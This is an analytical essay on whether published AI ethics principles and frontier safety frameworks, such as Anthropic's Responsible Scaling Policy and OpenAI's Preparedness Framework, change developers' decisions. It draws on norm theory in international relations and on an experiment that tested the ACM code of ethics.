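# Whether published AI ethics principles and safety frameworks change developer decisions

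## What are AI ethics principles and safety frameworks, and how could we tell that one changed a decision?

AI ethics principles are a short public list of values, such as fairness or accountability, that a company says will guide its AI work. A safety framework is a company's published plan for handling severe risks from its most capable models. It sets out which dangerous abilities staff will test for and which safeguards, such as a filter on harmful requests, a model with those abilities needs. It is hard to tell whether either kind of document changes what developers do, because a company may have written down only what it already intended.

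Google's principles of June 2018 are a typical list. Google set seven objectives for its AI applications, including social benefit, avoiding unfair bias, privacy and scientific rigour. It also listed four kinds of application it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google called the objectives "concrete standards" that would govern its research and products, and made the causal claim that they would "impact our business decisions".

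Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first safety framework in September 2023. A later version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), summarizes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures kept the risk below acceptable levels. A safety framework covers a few extreme dangers and ties particular findings about a model to particular responses, while Google's principles cover every AI product and leave judgments about trade-offs to whoever applies them.

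### Who writes, approves and amends them

Staff pressure led Google to write its AI principles, but executives settled the wording. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon project for which Google developed AI to analyse drone footage, and dozens resigned in May, as Kelleher reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Chief executive Sundar Pichai then worked on the principles with the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and other senior figures, according to 9to5Google's *Google's AI principles focus on social benefits & accountability* (2018).

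Executives could also change the principles. In February 2025 Google replaced the seven objectives with three tenets, which its *Our AI Principles* lists as bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google's *Responsible AI* cites the spread of the technology and a global competition for AI leadership as part of the background to the change. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes expert reviews of AI launches, "guided by our AI Principles", and a forum at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, that approves model releases.

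Safety frameworks usually have more formal procedures than ethics principles. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. The same two officers normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the deployment plans that depend on it.

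Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence on each model and makes recommendations. The company's leadership appoints the group, can decide without it, and makes the final decisions on releases and amendments, though the board can reverse them. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, assign a model's risk level and decide on its deployment.

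### From voluntary lists to legal duties

Google says it was among the first organisations to publish AI principles. Many other companies, governments and international bodies published their own in the late 2010s. Safety frameworks came later. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its first framework on 19 September of that year. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December.

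At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025, including those of Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA.

Legislators then took up the idea. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, as quoted by METR. Companies that sign the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act commit to defining measurable risk tiers.

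On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Californian and European rules, and kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own approach (OpenAI 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers single incidents that kill more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a new version of its policy and still described it as a "voluntary framework" in the announcement's first sentence (Anthropic 2026).

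### A framework, step by step

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff begin by describing a threat, meaning a way a model could lead to severe harm. OpenAI fully tracks a threat only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. One threat that meets these criteria is a terrorist with little training building a known biological weapon with a model's help.

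A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 would. It reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention.

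To estimate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, OpenAI then tests a version that almost never refuses, gives it the best supporting software, and treats the result as a lower bound. Before every covered deployment, it runs automated tests, each with a preset score indicating the model may have crossed a threshold. The biological tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release. If the results leave doubt, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory experiments.

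Staff compile the results in a report, and the group finds that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that more evidence is needed. The group bases this finding on all the evidence, including the quality of the tests, rather than on scores alone. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff list the ways the harm could still happen and match each with safeguards. They might train the model to refuse, monitor its use, limit access to trusted customers, or guard its files against theft. A second report records how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more testing of the safeguards, or finds them inadequate, and leadership decides. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a Critical one needs them during development as well.

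In 2026 OpenAI took a model named Astra through this sequence for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability after tests and expert assessments. After further evaluations, OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this was its first model at that level, and the rating called for stronger safeguards.

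Other developers' frameworks differ. Meta chooses its tests according to what a model can do instead of using a fixed set. Three of the twelve policies in METR's comparison contain no capability thresholds.

### Three kinds of decision

Engineering decisions cover how to build, train and protect a system, such as whether to block internet access in the environment where a model runs its own code. Evaluation decisions cover what to test, on which version of the model, and how thoroughly. Release decisions cover whether to release a model, when, to whom and on what terms.

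Outsiders seldom hear about decisions other than releases, so counting delayed launches can miss much of a framework's effect. OpenAI, for example, commits to start work on safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding that it has. If staff finish in time, the model launches on schedule and there is no delay to count. Anthropic credits its own policy with a similar effect, calling it a "forcing function", meaning a public goal that makes staff do work they would otherwise put off.

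### Four checks on a decision

The counterfactual effect of a set of principles or a safety framework is the difference between the decision a company made and the one it would have made without it. Nobody can observe that second decision, so any estimate has to rely on indirect evidence.

A text can have changed a decision only if it existed beforehand. Google published its principles on 7 June 2018, so they cannot explain anything it decided about Project Maven that April, though early drafts might explain a decision in May. Anthropic lists nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026, and only the version in force on the day of a decision can have bound anyone. A company that amends its text just before a decision may have done so to fit the decision.

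It matters whether the text required the decision, because a text that allows several decisions does little to explain the one the developer made. Google's first objective let it proceed where likely benefits "substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides", and two conscientious reviewers could apply that test to the same product and disagree. OpenAI's rule for a High model is much tighter, but leadership still judges whether safeguards are sufficient and may accept the risk that remains. OpenAI also reserves the right, on several conditions, to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones.

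A memo or test report that cites a principle or framework, written around the time of the decision, is good evidence that the text played a part. A blog post that credits the text months later is weaker evidence, because a company benefits from crediting its own promises. If no document cites the text, that tells us little either way, because staff who have followed a rule for years may no longer mention it.

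To tell whether a framework changed a decision, we need to ask whether something else would have been enough to cause it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains why the company slowed its work that summer, pausing one kind of training for two weeks and holding its largest planned run. It cites both evidence that Astra might be Critical and an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. After the incident, OpenAI had immediately paused some work with models that could run code or reach the internet. The framework was more than a year old by then and OpenAI cited it by name, which is evidence that it influenced the decision. But the incident alone might have been enough, and OpenAI does not say when the two-week pause began.

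Bad publicity, a shortage of computing power or pressure from customers can also be enough to cause a decision. So can the law. Where SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, the developer may have added a new safeguard because of the statute. The hardest rival cause to rule out is the caution that led a company to write a framework, since that caution would probably have shaped the decision anyway.

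### What one delay can prove

An invented example shows why the checks matter. Suppose a company would delay a risky model 60% of the time with a framework and 40% of the time without one. The framework's counterfactual effect is 20 percentage points, which is large. Now suppose an observer who doesn't know whether the framework matters sees a single delay. That delay was 60% likely if the framework matters and 40% likely if it makes no difference, so it multiplies the odds that the framework matters by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. An observer who began at 50% should move to 60%, and one who began at 25% should move to 33%.

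More cases add evidence slowly. A launch without delay multiplies the odds by 0.4 ÷ 0.6, which cancels one delay. If the company delays six of ten risky models, matching the 60% figure, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 would take eight more delays than on-time launches, or about forty models at that rate.

Even an observer who was certain of the effect could not credit the framework with any particular delay. Of every 60 delays, 40 would have happened anyway, so the chance that the framework made the difference is one in three, provided that it never leads the company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. A good check lowers the 40% chance that the company would have delayed without its framework. If other evidence showed that this chance was only 5%, one delay would multiply the odds that the framework has an effect by 12.

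### Which evidence counts for most

Experiments provide the strongest evidence because researchers show the text to a randomly chosen group and withhold it from another, so any systematic difference between the groups comes from the text. But participants usually decide invented cases with nothing at stake, so the results are much better evidence of how reading a code affects decisions than of how working under one does.

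An insider's account of a real decision ranks next. Someone who was present can report which options were open, who cited the text and what other pressures the company faced. But this is one person's version, and that person often has a grievance or a reputation to protect. Interviews with many employees even out these biases and are the best guide to how companies usually treat such texts, but they rank lower here because they seldom establish what would have happened in a particular case without the text.

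A single case that an outsider pieces together from public documents is weaker evidence than these. The documents can usually establish whether the text came before the decision and what it required, but they rarely rule out other causes. When they don't, the case provides about as much evidence as the single delay in the example.

Compliance scores, in which a reviewer grades a company's conduct against its published text, are the weakest evidence of influence because they include no comparison with a company that lacks the text. A high score is equally consistent with a company changing its conduct to follow the text and a company writing down what it already did. A low score is more informative, because if a company skipped tests it had promised, the promise did not lead it to run them.

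## What do constructivist critics say that norm research gets wrong?

Constructivist critics say that norm research reifies norms, treating them as things with fixed meanings that act on people from outside. Norms are shared standards of proper behaviour for a given kind of actor, and scholars of international relations have argued for more than twenty years over whether they have definite, shared meanings. Most scholars on both sides are constructivists, who explain behaviour by shared ideas and identities as well as by power and material interest. The critics hold that people give a norm its meaning when they decide what it requires in a particular case. If they are right, two companies could publish the same sentence and, in good faith, do different things. Grading a company's conduct against its own published text makes sense only if the text has a definite meaning that the grader and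 the company's staff share.

### The life cycle of a norm

Most of the critics start from *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), which defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. A norm differs from other rules in that people morally disapprove of those who break it and may praise those who keep it.

Researchers cannot observe a norm directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for the justifications people give. For example, the United States explained why it felt compelled to keep using land mines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to do unless it recognised an emerging norm against them. Finnemore and Sikkink identify a norm by evidence other than the behaviour they want it to explain, because inferring the norm from compliance would make the argument circular.

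"International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" divides a successful norm's history into three stages and argues that a different mechanism drives each. Persuasion drives the first stage, emergence. People with strong views about proper conduct, called norm entrepreneurs, win over a first group of governments, usually by working through an organisation. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped to found what became the Red Cross, which had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medics as spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs often win support by renaming a practice. Campaigners against "female circumcision" had few supporters until they called it mutilation and linked it to violence against women.

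Once enough governments have adopted a norm, others follow quickly in a "cascade", often without any pressure at home. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at roughly a third of all states, provided that these include the states without which the norm could not achieve its purpose. By May 1997 about 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines, and by December 124 had joined the treaty, although the United States refused. At this stage norms spread through socialisation, in which governments and campaign groups praise those who conform, censure those who don't, and sometimes add sanctions. Leaders give way because they want legitimacy, want to belong, or want others to think well of them. The pace can change greatly. For example, twenty states gave women the vote between the Seneca Falls meeting of 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years.

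In the last stage, internalisation, people follow a norm without debating it, mostly because of professional training and habit. Few people today debate whether women should vote, for example. Such a norm is very powerful but hard to detect because nobody mentions it. Many norms never reach this stage.

Safety frameworks have spread in a similar pattern, from Anthropic's first policy to the promises sixteen companies made at Seoul. But a parliament that gives women the vote has already done most of what the suffrage norm requires, whereas a company that publishes a safety framework still has to carry out the tests and put the safeguards in place. The spread of published frameworks is therefore weak evidence that developers have changed their decisions.

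Finnemore and Sikkink cite several scholars who expect clear and specific norms to have more effect than ambiguous and complex ones. If that is right, OpenAI's capability thresholds should change more decisions than Google's 2018 objectives did, though the thresholds are not simple.

### Duty and calculation

Someone may follow a norm because it seems proper or because it serves their interests. The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen call the first kind of reasoning the "logic of appropriateness", in which a person asks what kind of situation this is and what someone in their position should do. They contrast it with a logic of consequences, in which a person asks how to get what they want.

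Finnemore and Sikkink think it is a mistake to treat norms and rational choice as opposites. Conforming to a norm can serve a government's interests. Norm entrepreneurs usually calculate shrewdly how to change what other people want, which Finnemore and Sikkink call "strategic social construction". Acting from duty also involves choice, since hard decisions are often hard because two duties conflict.

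An AI company's decisions can also mix duty and self-interest. A head of safety might hold back a model because that is what a responsible developer does, and the chief executive might agree because an incident would drive away customers. Outsiders would see the same delay under either motive, so they can tell which one prevails only when the two would lead to different decisions.

### Norms and the people who interpret them

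Hofferberth and Weber's *Lost in Translation* (2015) criticizes constructivist norm research for detaching norms from the actors who interpret them. In the life-cycle account, a norm passes from one government to the next and changes what each does. Pratt (2019), in *From Norms to Normative Configurations*, compares this way of studying norms to epidemiology. According to Pratt, Hofferberth and Weber instead describe norms as linguistic devices that people use to make sense of a situation, and they recommend interpretive methods. They draw on pragmatist theories of action, in which people work out their goals while they act instead of applying values they already hold.

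The objection matters for Google's 2018 test of benefits against risks because reviewers have to decide which benefits count, how far ahead to look and by how much the benefits must exceed the risks. Those judgments largely determine the outcome, so a researcher who records only that the principle led to a rejection leaves out what explains it.

The political scientist Antje Wiener has developed a similar criticism over many years. Wiener (2007), in *The Dual Quality of Norms and Governance beyond the State*, contrasts a behaviourist perspective, which explains compliance by the logic of appropriateness or the force of argument, with a societal perspective. She argues that norms have a "dual quality" because they structure what people do and people also construct them by interacting. Wiener (2009), in *Enacting Meaning in Use*, studies "meaning-in-use", the meaning that an individual gives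 a norm in practice. Culture and experience shape these meanings, and Wiener proposes interviews to bring them out, especially when a norm is in dispute.

Orchard and Wiener (2023), in *Norms and Norm Contestation*, apply this criticism to the norm life cycle. In their reading, Finnemore and Sikkink confine norm entrepreneurs to the first stage and overlook those inside governments, such as a US president. Finnemore and Sikkink also expect domestic politics to matter less as a norm becomes established, and treat its meaning as settled once international institutions have adopted it. Orchard and Wiener call this belief in a settled meaning a "stability assumption", under which the people who later apply the norm can only accept it.

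Part of this criticism is unfair. Finnemore and Sikkink describe the Red Cross collecting and publicising violations long after governments signed the first Geneva Convention, and they accept that domestic norms lead governments to interpret international ones differently. The criticism that they treat norms as too stable is stronger. They say that people often disagree about what a norm is and what would violate it, but they expect formal rules to clear up much of the disagreement.

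Orchard and Wiener expect disagreement about norms to continue, and they describe three forms of it. In reactive contestation, people object to a breach of a norm or to a demand to comply with it. In proactive contestation, they engage with a norm to work out what it should require. In interpretive contestation, they understand the norm differently, often without noticing.

A 2008 dispute over the "responsibility to protect", a doctrine about shielding populations from mass atrocities, is an example of interpretive contestation. When Myanmar's government was limiting foreign aid after Cyclone Nargis, the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, invoked the doctrine and suggested that the UN Security Council authorise aid without the government's consent. Ed Luck, the UN's special adviser on the doctrine, called this a misapplication. But France had understood human protection since the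 1980s as covering emergencies of every kind, so Kouchner was applying the norm as his government understood it.

Orchard and Wiener argue that large organisations are especially prone to such unnoticed differences as a norm passes down to the people who have to apply it. OpenAI is one such organisation. Its High threshold in biology depends on whether a model gives a novice "meaningfully" more help. A staff biologist might take that to mean that novices complete more steps of a laboratory procedure, while a manager might take it to mean that they could finish a weapon. Both would say they were applying the threshold, and they might not discover the difference until a model met the biologist's test but not the manager's.

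Wiener regards open dispute over norms as healthy. Orchard and Wiener argue that everyone affected by a norm should have regular opportunities to contest it, because this makes the norm more legitimate. When a company's leaders appoint the reviewers and can decide without them, very few of the people affected have such opportunities.

### The language of the researchers

Engelkamp and Glaab (2015), in *Writing Norms*, argue that the language of norm research plays down ambiguity and so shuts out other ways of reading and writing about norms. They give Finnemore and Sikkink's article a "double reading", inspired by the philosopher Jacques Derrida, in which they trace the oppositions that its argument relies on and then retell some of its stories in ways that unsettle those oppositions. The article's labels illustrate the problem, because sorting governments into norm leaders, norm followers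 and norm breakers requires first deciding what the norm means.

*'Writing Norms'*, a related conference abstract by Glaab and Engelkamp, calls scholars powerful actors whose publications help to stabilise certain accounts of a norm. Similarly, a developer writing its first safety framework could easily treat METR's comparison of company policies as the definition of a proper one, which would turn METR's description into a standard.

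Engelkamp and Glaab had earlier argued more broadly, with Judith Renner, that norm researchers practise a "politics of reality" by favouring dominant, seemingly global norms over competing ones in their concepts and choice of cases. They said, for example, that researchers use persuasion, empathy and altruism to explain the conduct of people who promote global norms, but hardly ever apply those concepts to people who resisted such norms in colonial and post-colonial settings.

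Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2014), in *From the Heart of Darkness*, replied that this programme distorts what constructivists have achieved, uses the terms "Western" and "local" without reflection, and lacks the tools to judge political processes. They pointed out that researchers on socialisation do study pressure and coercion, and that specialists on persuasion think it is very unlikely to succeed.

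In their reply, *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, Engelkamp, Glaab and Renner (2014) deny having said that norm researchers ignore power. They object that these researchers present the spread of a norm as progress and treat its recipients as passive and without values of their own. They also defend their interest in local meanings, citing work on the Haitian struggle against colonial rule. The conception of human rights that developed in that struggle gave more weight to basic needs than Western versions did.

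Finnemore and Sikkink don't seem to mistake norms for progress, since they remark that norms of racial superiority and divine right were once powerful because people believed in them. But their two main cases are votes for women and the laws of war, which gives the critics some support. The complaint in *From the Heart of Darkness* that norm research lacks tools of judgment is the hardest to answer. An analyst can show that a company and its critics understand "acceptable risk" differently and still have no grounds for calling either understanding too lax.

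### Was it torture?

Pratt's leading example is the American use of "enhanced interrogation". Many observers considered the methods torture, and some scholars said that the norm against torture had been violated, or had even died. The officials who defended the methods said that what they had done was not torture. They did not call the prohibition illegitimate or claim that torture was acceptable in this case. Pratt cites an interview with John Rizzo, a former senior CIA lawyer, on this point.

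A scholar who calls the officials violators, or calls the episode "norm erosion", assumes that the prohibition on torture covered the methods, which is the question in dispute. Pratt wants scholars to investigate what the officials were contesting or trying to change. This is a point about method, not a defence of the officials, and Pratt admits in a footnote to thinking, when "off the clock", that the methods were torture.

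Two further cases follow the same pattern. Practitioners who work with private military contractors agree that mercenaries have no place in war but insist that contractors are not mercenaries. Those who built the programme of targeted drone killings accept the prohibition on assassination but deny that it covers what they do. In all three cases, the wording of the prohibition stayed the same while officials changed what counted as obeying it.

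Pratt is right that the word "violation" can assume what a scholar needs to show, but avoiding the word does not make the officials' reading honest. Scholars can test its honesty. The denial would look like an excuse if the officials had called the same methods torture when other governments used them, or had adopted their definition only after they wanted to use the methods. The same tests apply to an AI developer that denies crossing its own threshold. A definition that staff wrote before seeing the results deserves far more trust than one they wrote afterwards.

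Pratt proposes studying "normative configurations" instead of norms. These are arrangements of ongoing practices that regulate particular actions, direct people towards certain values and give them ways to contest the rules.

In de-reification, the researcher breaks up what looks like a single norm into the institutions, people, rules and routines that keep it stable, and notes where they conflict. In attributing agency, the researcher looks for the points where change is most likely to begin, such as a contested term, a new technology or an organisation open to new ideas. Pratt looks for these points in situations as well as in remarkable individuals, because anyone involved may change what they do. In tracing transactions, the researcher follows the sequence of events and asks how each event changed the people involved and the problem they faced. If no sequence leads from the suspected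 starting point to the outcome, the researcher has picked the wrong starting point.

OpenAI's handling of Astra would suit this method. De-reification would separate the Preparedness Framework into its tests, its reviewers and its leaders' final say. Change would be most likely in the two judgments about whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Tracing transactions would mean studying the weeks before the Critical rating to see whether the staff's understanding of "Critical" changed. Most of the documents that could show this are confidential. Pratt says researchers struggle to find norms in corporations that guard proprietary practices, and thinks the approach helps there, but it cannot give researchers access to the files.

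### Do the critics escape their own objection?

Niemann and Schillinger (2016), in *Contestation 'all the way down'?*, examine how Wiener's concepts work together and argue that her approach ends up treating norms as facts again, despite its starting point. If contestation disrupts a norm, the norm must normally have a settled meaning, which is the belief Wiener set out to criticise. They conclude that norm researchers have yet to find a way to theorise contestation as part of norms rather than as a disruption to them.

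Pratt also worries about the opposite danger. If a norm is entirely a product of interpretation, it changes whenever the interpretation changes and explains nothing. Researchers then have to choose between treating norms as fixed objects and treating them as having no effect. Pratt thinks Hofferberth and Weber don't fully avoid either problem, because they keep the norm as an entity in their theory and study how people interpret it, but neglect the practices that make it look stable.

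Studying normative configurations may still leave the researcher to decide what a norm means. Pratt tells the investigator to find the practices that together produce "a particular set of regulative outcomes", but someone has to choose those outcomes. A researcher who studies how officials kept to the ban on torture has again decided what counts as torture. The method makes that decision easier to see and requires the researcher to record what the officials thought they were doing. Pratt also concedes that ordinary talk of norms works well where a rule is distinct and the break with the past is obvious. The case for configurations is strongest where a rule's wording stays the same while the practice changes.

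### Measuring compliance when meanings move

If people can always reinterpret a norm, measuring compliance with it may seem impossible. *Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms* (Duck of Minerva, 2022) points out that scholars study norms because they think norms matter, but it is unclear how inherently uncertain norms could constrain anyone. *On the meaning(s) of norms* (Linsenmaier, Schmidt and Spandler, 2021) argues that scholars have underestimated the role of ambiguity in what norms mean.

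Whether compliance with a norm can be measured depends on how strong a claim the critics are making. If there is never any answer to what a norm requires, nobody can keep or break one, and "violation" is only a word people use against their opponents. Wiener makes the milder claim that norms are stable over particular periods, though always flexible. On that view, people at a given time agree about the clear cases and argue about the rest, and a reviewer can measure compliance as long as they state which reading, at which date, the score assumes.

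A hypothetical framework contains ten promises. All reviewers agree that the company kept six of them, which were plain promises to run a named test or publish a report. The other four depend on words such as "sufficient", and the company kept them on a lenient reading but broke them on a strict one. Reporting both scores, 60% on the strict reading and 100% on the lenient one, shows that 40 percentage points depend on interpretation, which a single score would hide. If the gap narrows in the next version of the framework, the company has made its promises more definite, and if it widens, the company has given itself more room for interpretation.

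### When a company writes its own norm

Finnemore and Sikkink wrote mainly about governments facing standards that others had promoted. A company with a safety framework writes its own standard, interprets it, judges its own compliance and can amend it.

A company's safety framework may not itself be a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink define norms by a community's shared judgment, and a company's rule does not gain that by being published. The norm is more plausibly an expectation among staff, rival companies, outside evaluators and some legislators that a responsible developer of powerful models publishes a safety plan and keeps to it. Each framework is then one company's interpretation of that norm. A company can amend its interpretation whenever it likes, but the expectation remains, and the people who hold it may demand a justification.

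A company can also avoid a recorded breach by rewriting its own safety framework, whereas a government that wants to use land mines cannot rewrite the land-mine treaty alone. If a company's model is about to cross a capability threshold, the company can raise the threshold, and its records will then show full compliance. An outsider should therefore also compare the company's decision with the version of the framework that was in force before the company came under pressure to change it.

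Legislators can take back some of this control. California's SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, which gives people outside the company a say in what the framework means. *Circular Dynamics of International Norms and Institutions* (2025) describes how local versions of a norm often spread to other places and into international rules. Safety frameworks moved from company policy into statute in a similar way.

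Hofferberth (2017), in *And of course our major contribution remains to run a decent business*, applied the interpretive approach to a company, studying how Shell understood its responsibilities in Nigeria. The study draws on the same theorists of action and social relations whose influence Pratt finds in *Lost in Translation*. In the early 1990s, protests over oil revenue and pollution, many of them by the Ogoni people, led Shell to suspend its operations in the Niger Delta. The Nigerian government sent in the military and, in November 1995, executed Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight other Ogoni activists. Hofferberth analysed four of Shell's public documents: a newspaper advertisement from November 1995, the 1998 sustainability report, a statement on settling the Saro-Wiwa case out of court in 2009, and a later web page.

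Public relations staff wrote these documents to show the company in a good light, but Hofferberth still treats them as evidence of which expectations the company recognised and which responsibilities it accepted. The documents are inconsistent. In 1995 Shell insisted that politics was a matter for governments. In its 1998 report, Shell promised to promote humanitarian values in Nigeria but then went back to describing itself as an economic actor. Hofferberth concludes that Shell never made sense of the crisis or of its own role in it.

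Hofferberth's Shell case uses four documents, selected for their prominence, which can show what Shell was prepared to say in public but not what its managers in Nigeria decided. Hofferberth offers the case as an illustration of the approach, not a test of it. Successive versions of a developer's safety framework have the same limitation. They are good evidence of how the developer's view of its responsibilities has changed, but researchers would also need working records to learn anything about its decisions.

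Hofferberth also warns sceptics against attributing every corporate decision to profit. Anyone can find a commercial reason for a decision after the event, so the profit explanation can never be proved wrong, and managers often disagree about which option would be most profitable. A sceptic who thinks that commercial interest delayed a model, and that the framework played no part, should be able to say which option looked most profitable before the company decided.

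### What to look for in a developer's records

According to the norm life cycle, decisions should converge on the text of a safety framework as staff internalise it. With each new AI model, reviewers should disagree less about what the framework requires, and exceptions should become rarer. Teams that had no part in writing the framework should follow it too. Memos might cite it often in the early years, when people still have to justify following it, and seldom later. New safety staff would arrive already trained in its methods, much as doctors arrive trained to value life above all else.

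Wiener and Pratt give us reason to expect the same words to lead to different decisions, so two developers with nearly identical thresholds might treat similar models differently. If they are right, minutes and reports should contain arguments over terms such as "meaningfully" and "sufficient", and the results should depend on who took part and how they had settled earlier cases. The text would still matter, because staff would have to argue in its terms. A manager who wanted to launch would need to show that the safeguards were sufficient, and could not simply point to the revenue. But the text influences decisions only if these arguments sometimes change what happens, such as whether a launch goes ahead on the planned day.

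A company could publish a framework out of calculated interest and go on making decisions as before. Finnemore and Sikkink give legitimacy as one reason governments join a norm cascade, and a company could publish a framework for the same reason. Staff would run the tests they already ran, launch when they had already planned to, and mention the framework mainly in documents for outsiders. Sociologists call this gap between an organisation's public policy and its daily work "decoupling".

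When recent records do not mention a framework, older ones can help to show whether staff have internalised it or nobody uses it. If staff began testing more thoroughly soon after the framework appeared and kept it up, they probably do not mention it because following it has become a habit. It also helps to find a case where someone departed from the text. Colleagues would object, or at least ask why, if they had internalised the framework, but not if they had never used it.

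## Do developers decide differently after reading an ethics code?

In the experiment that tests this most directly, developers who had read an ethics code made much the same choices as those who had not. But the experiment was too small to detect a moderate effect, and participants only said what they would do. Later experiments suggest that reminders and training can change some of what people write or build, and most developers in surveys say they take ethics principles into account. There appears to be no published randomised trial of an ethics code, checklist or documentation rule inside an AI company.

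### The experiment on the ACM code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, says its code of ethics should serve as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested that claim on 63 students and 105 professionals. The students came from a third-year software engineering course and earned extra credit. The professionals were American developers with at least five years' experience, recruited through a survey company.

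Participants imagined that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of 34 students and 56 professionals that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The other 29 students and 49 professionals read that the backbone was the ACM code, saw a short version of it, and could open the full text in another tab.

Everyone then chose between two actions, or answered "unsure", in eleven scenarios shown in random order. One scenario resembled a dispute between the self-driving car company Waymo and Uber over code that an engineer had taken home. In the scenario, a developer could download data to a personal hard drive or stay late at the office. Another resembled Volkswagen's "Dieselgate" software, which cut a car's emissions only when it detected an inspection. Most of the others came from questions that programmers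 had posted online about topics such as collecting user data and being honest with customers. The researchers favoured scenarios that had divided people in a pilot, because a code can hardly change an answer that everyone already gives.

McNamara and colleagues compared the two groups' answers to each scenario, adjusting for the number of comparisons, and found no statistically significant difference in any scenario, among students or professionals. Leaving out two students who had barely looked at the code did not change this result. In the emissions scenario, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code chose to write the cheating software, as did 21 of the 56 who did not see it.

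### How large an effect could it have missed?

If half of the professionals would choose the stricter answer without the code, chance alone would typically separate groups of 49 and 56 by about 10 percentage points, since √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/49 + 1/56)) is 0.098. Chance becomes an unlikely explanation once the gap is about twice that, or roughly 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the study needed a true effect of about 27 points, 2.8 times the typical chance gap. For the students, the same calculation gives 35 points.

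If the code had moved ten in every hundred professionals to the stricter answer, the experiment would have had about a one in six chance of detecting it. It would have detected even a large effect of 20 percentage points only about half the time. Correcting for the eleven comparisons lowers both chances.

The widest gap among the professionals was in a scenario about intellectual property, where 71% of those who saw the code chose a particular answer, compared with 50% of those who didn't. Even if the code had no effect, a gap that unusual would appear in at least one of the eleven scenarios in roughly one study in four. The students showed no similar gap (45% and 47%), so chance is the likelier explanation.

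The experiment is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect but only weak evidence against a modest one. In a 2018 NC State news release, Murphy-Hill carefully said that the team was "unable to find any effect". Later writers have sometimes gone further. For example, *Why do we do this?* (Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment for the claim that the ACM code has little apparent impact on technology professionals, although the experiment measured only stated intentions in invented scenarios.

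The control group also heard that the company had strong ethical standards. The experiment therefore compared a specific code with a general statement, and if the statement had already made people more careful, the code had less room to change their decisions. In other fields, McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people with a code made fewer unethical decisions and two that found no significant effect, including the experiment on business students that they had adapted.

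News stories may have more influence than codes. None of the 19 students who mentioned Dieselgate afterwards had chosen to write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 had. But the researchers did not choose who knew the story, and students who follow such news may differ in other ways.

### Reading a code and working under a policy

Reading a code once is a poor model of working under a company policy, because employees encounter a policy repeatedly, in training, on review forms and in meetings where colleagues cite it. A policy can also affect people who have never read it. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires staff to report on the safeguards for a model with High capability before leadership decides whether to release it.

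The ACM experiment tested whether reading an ethics code changes the decisions people make alone. A list of values like Google's 2018 objectives would have to influence an engineer in the same way if the project never reached a formal review. The null result is therefore more relevant to ethics principles than to safety frameworks, which rely on procedures.

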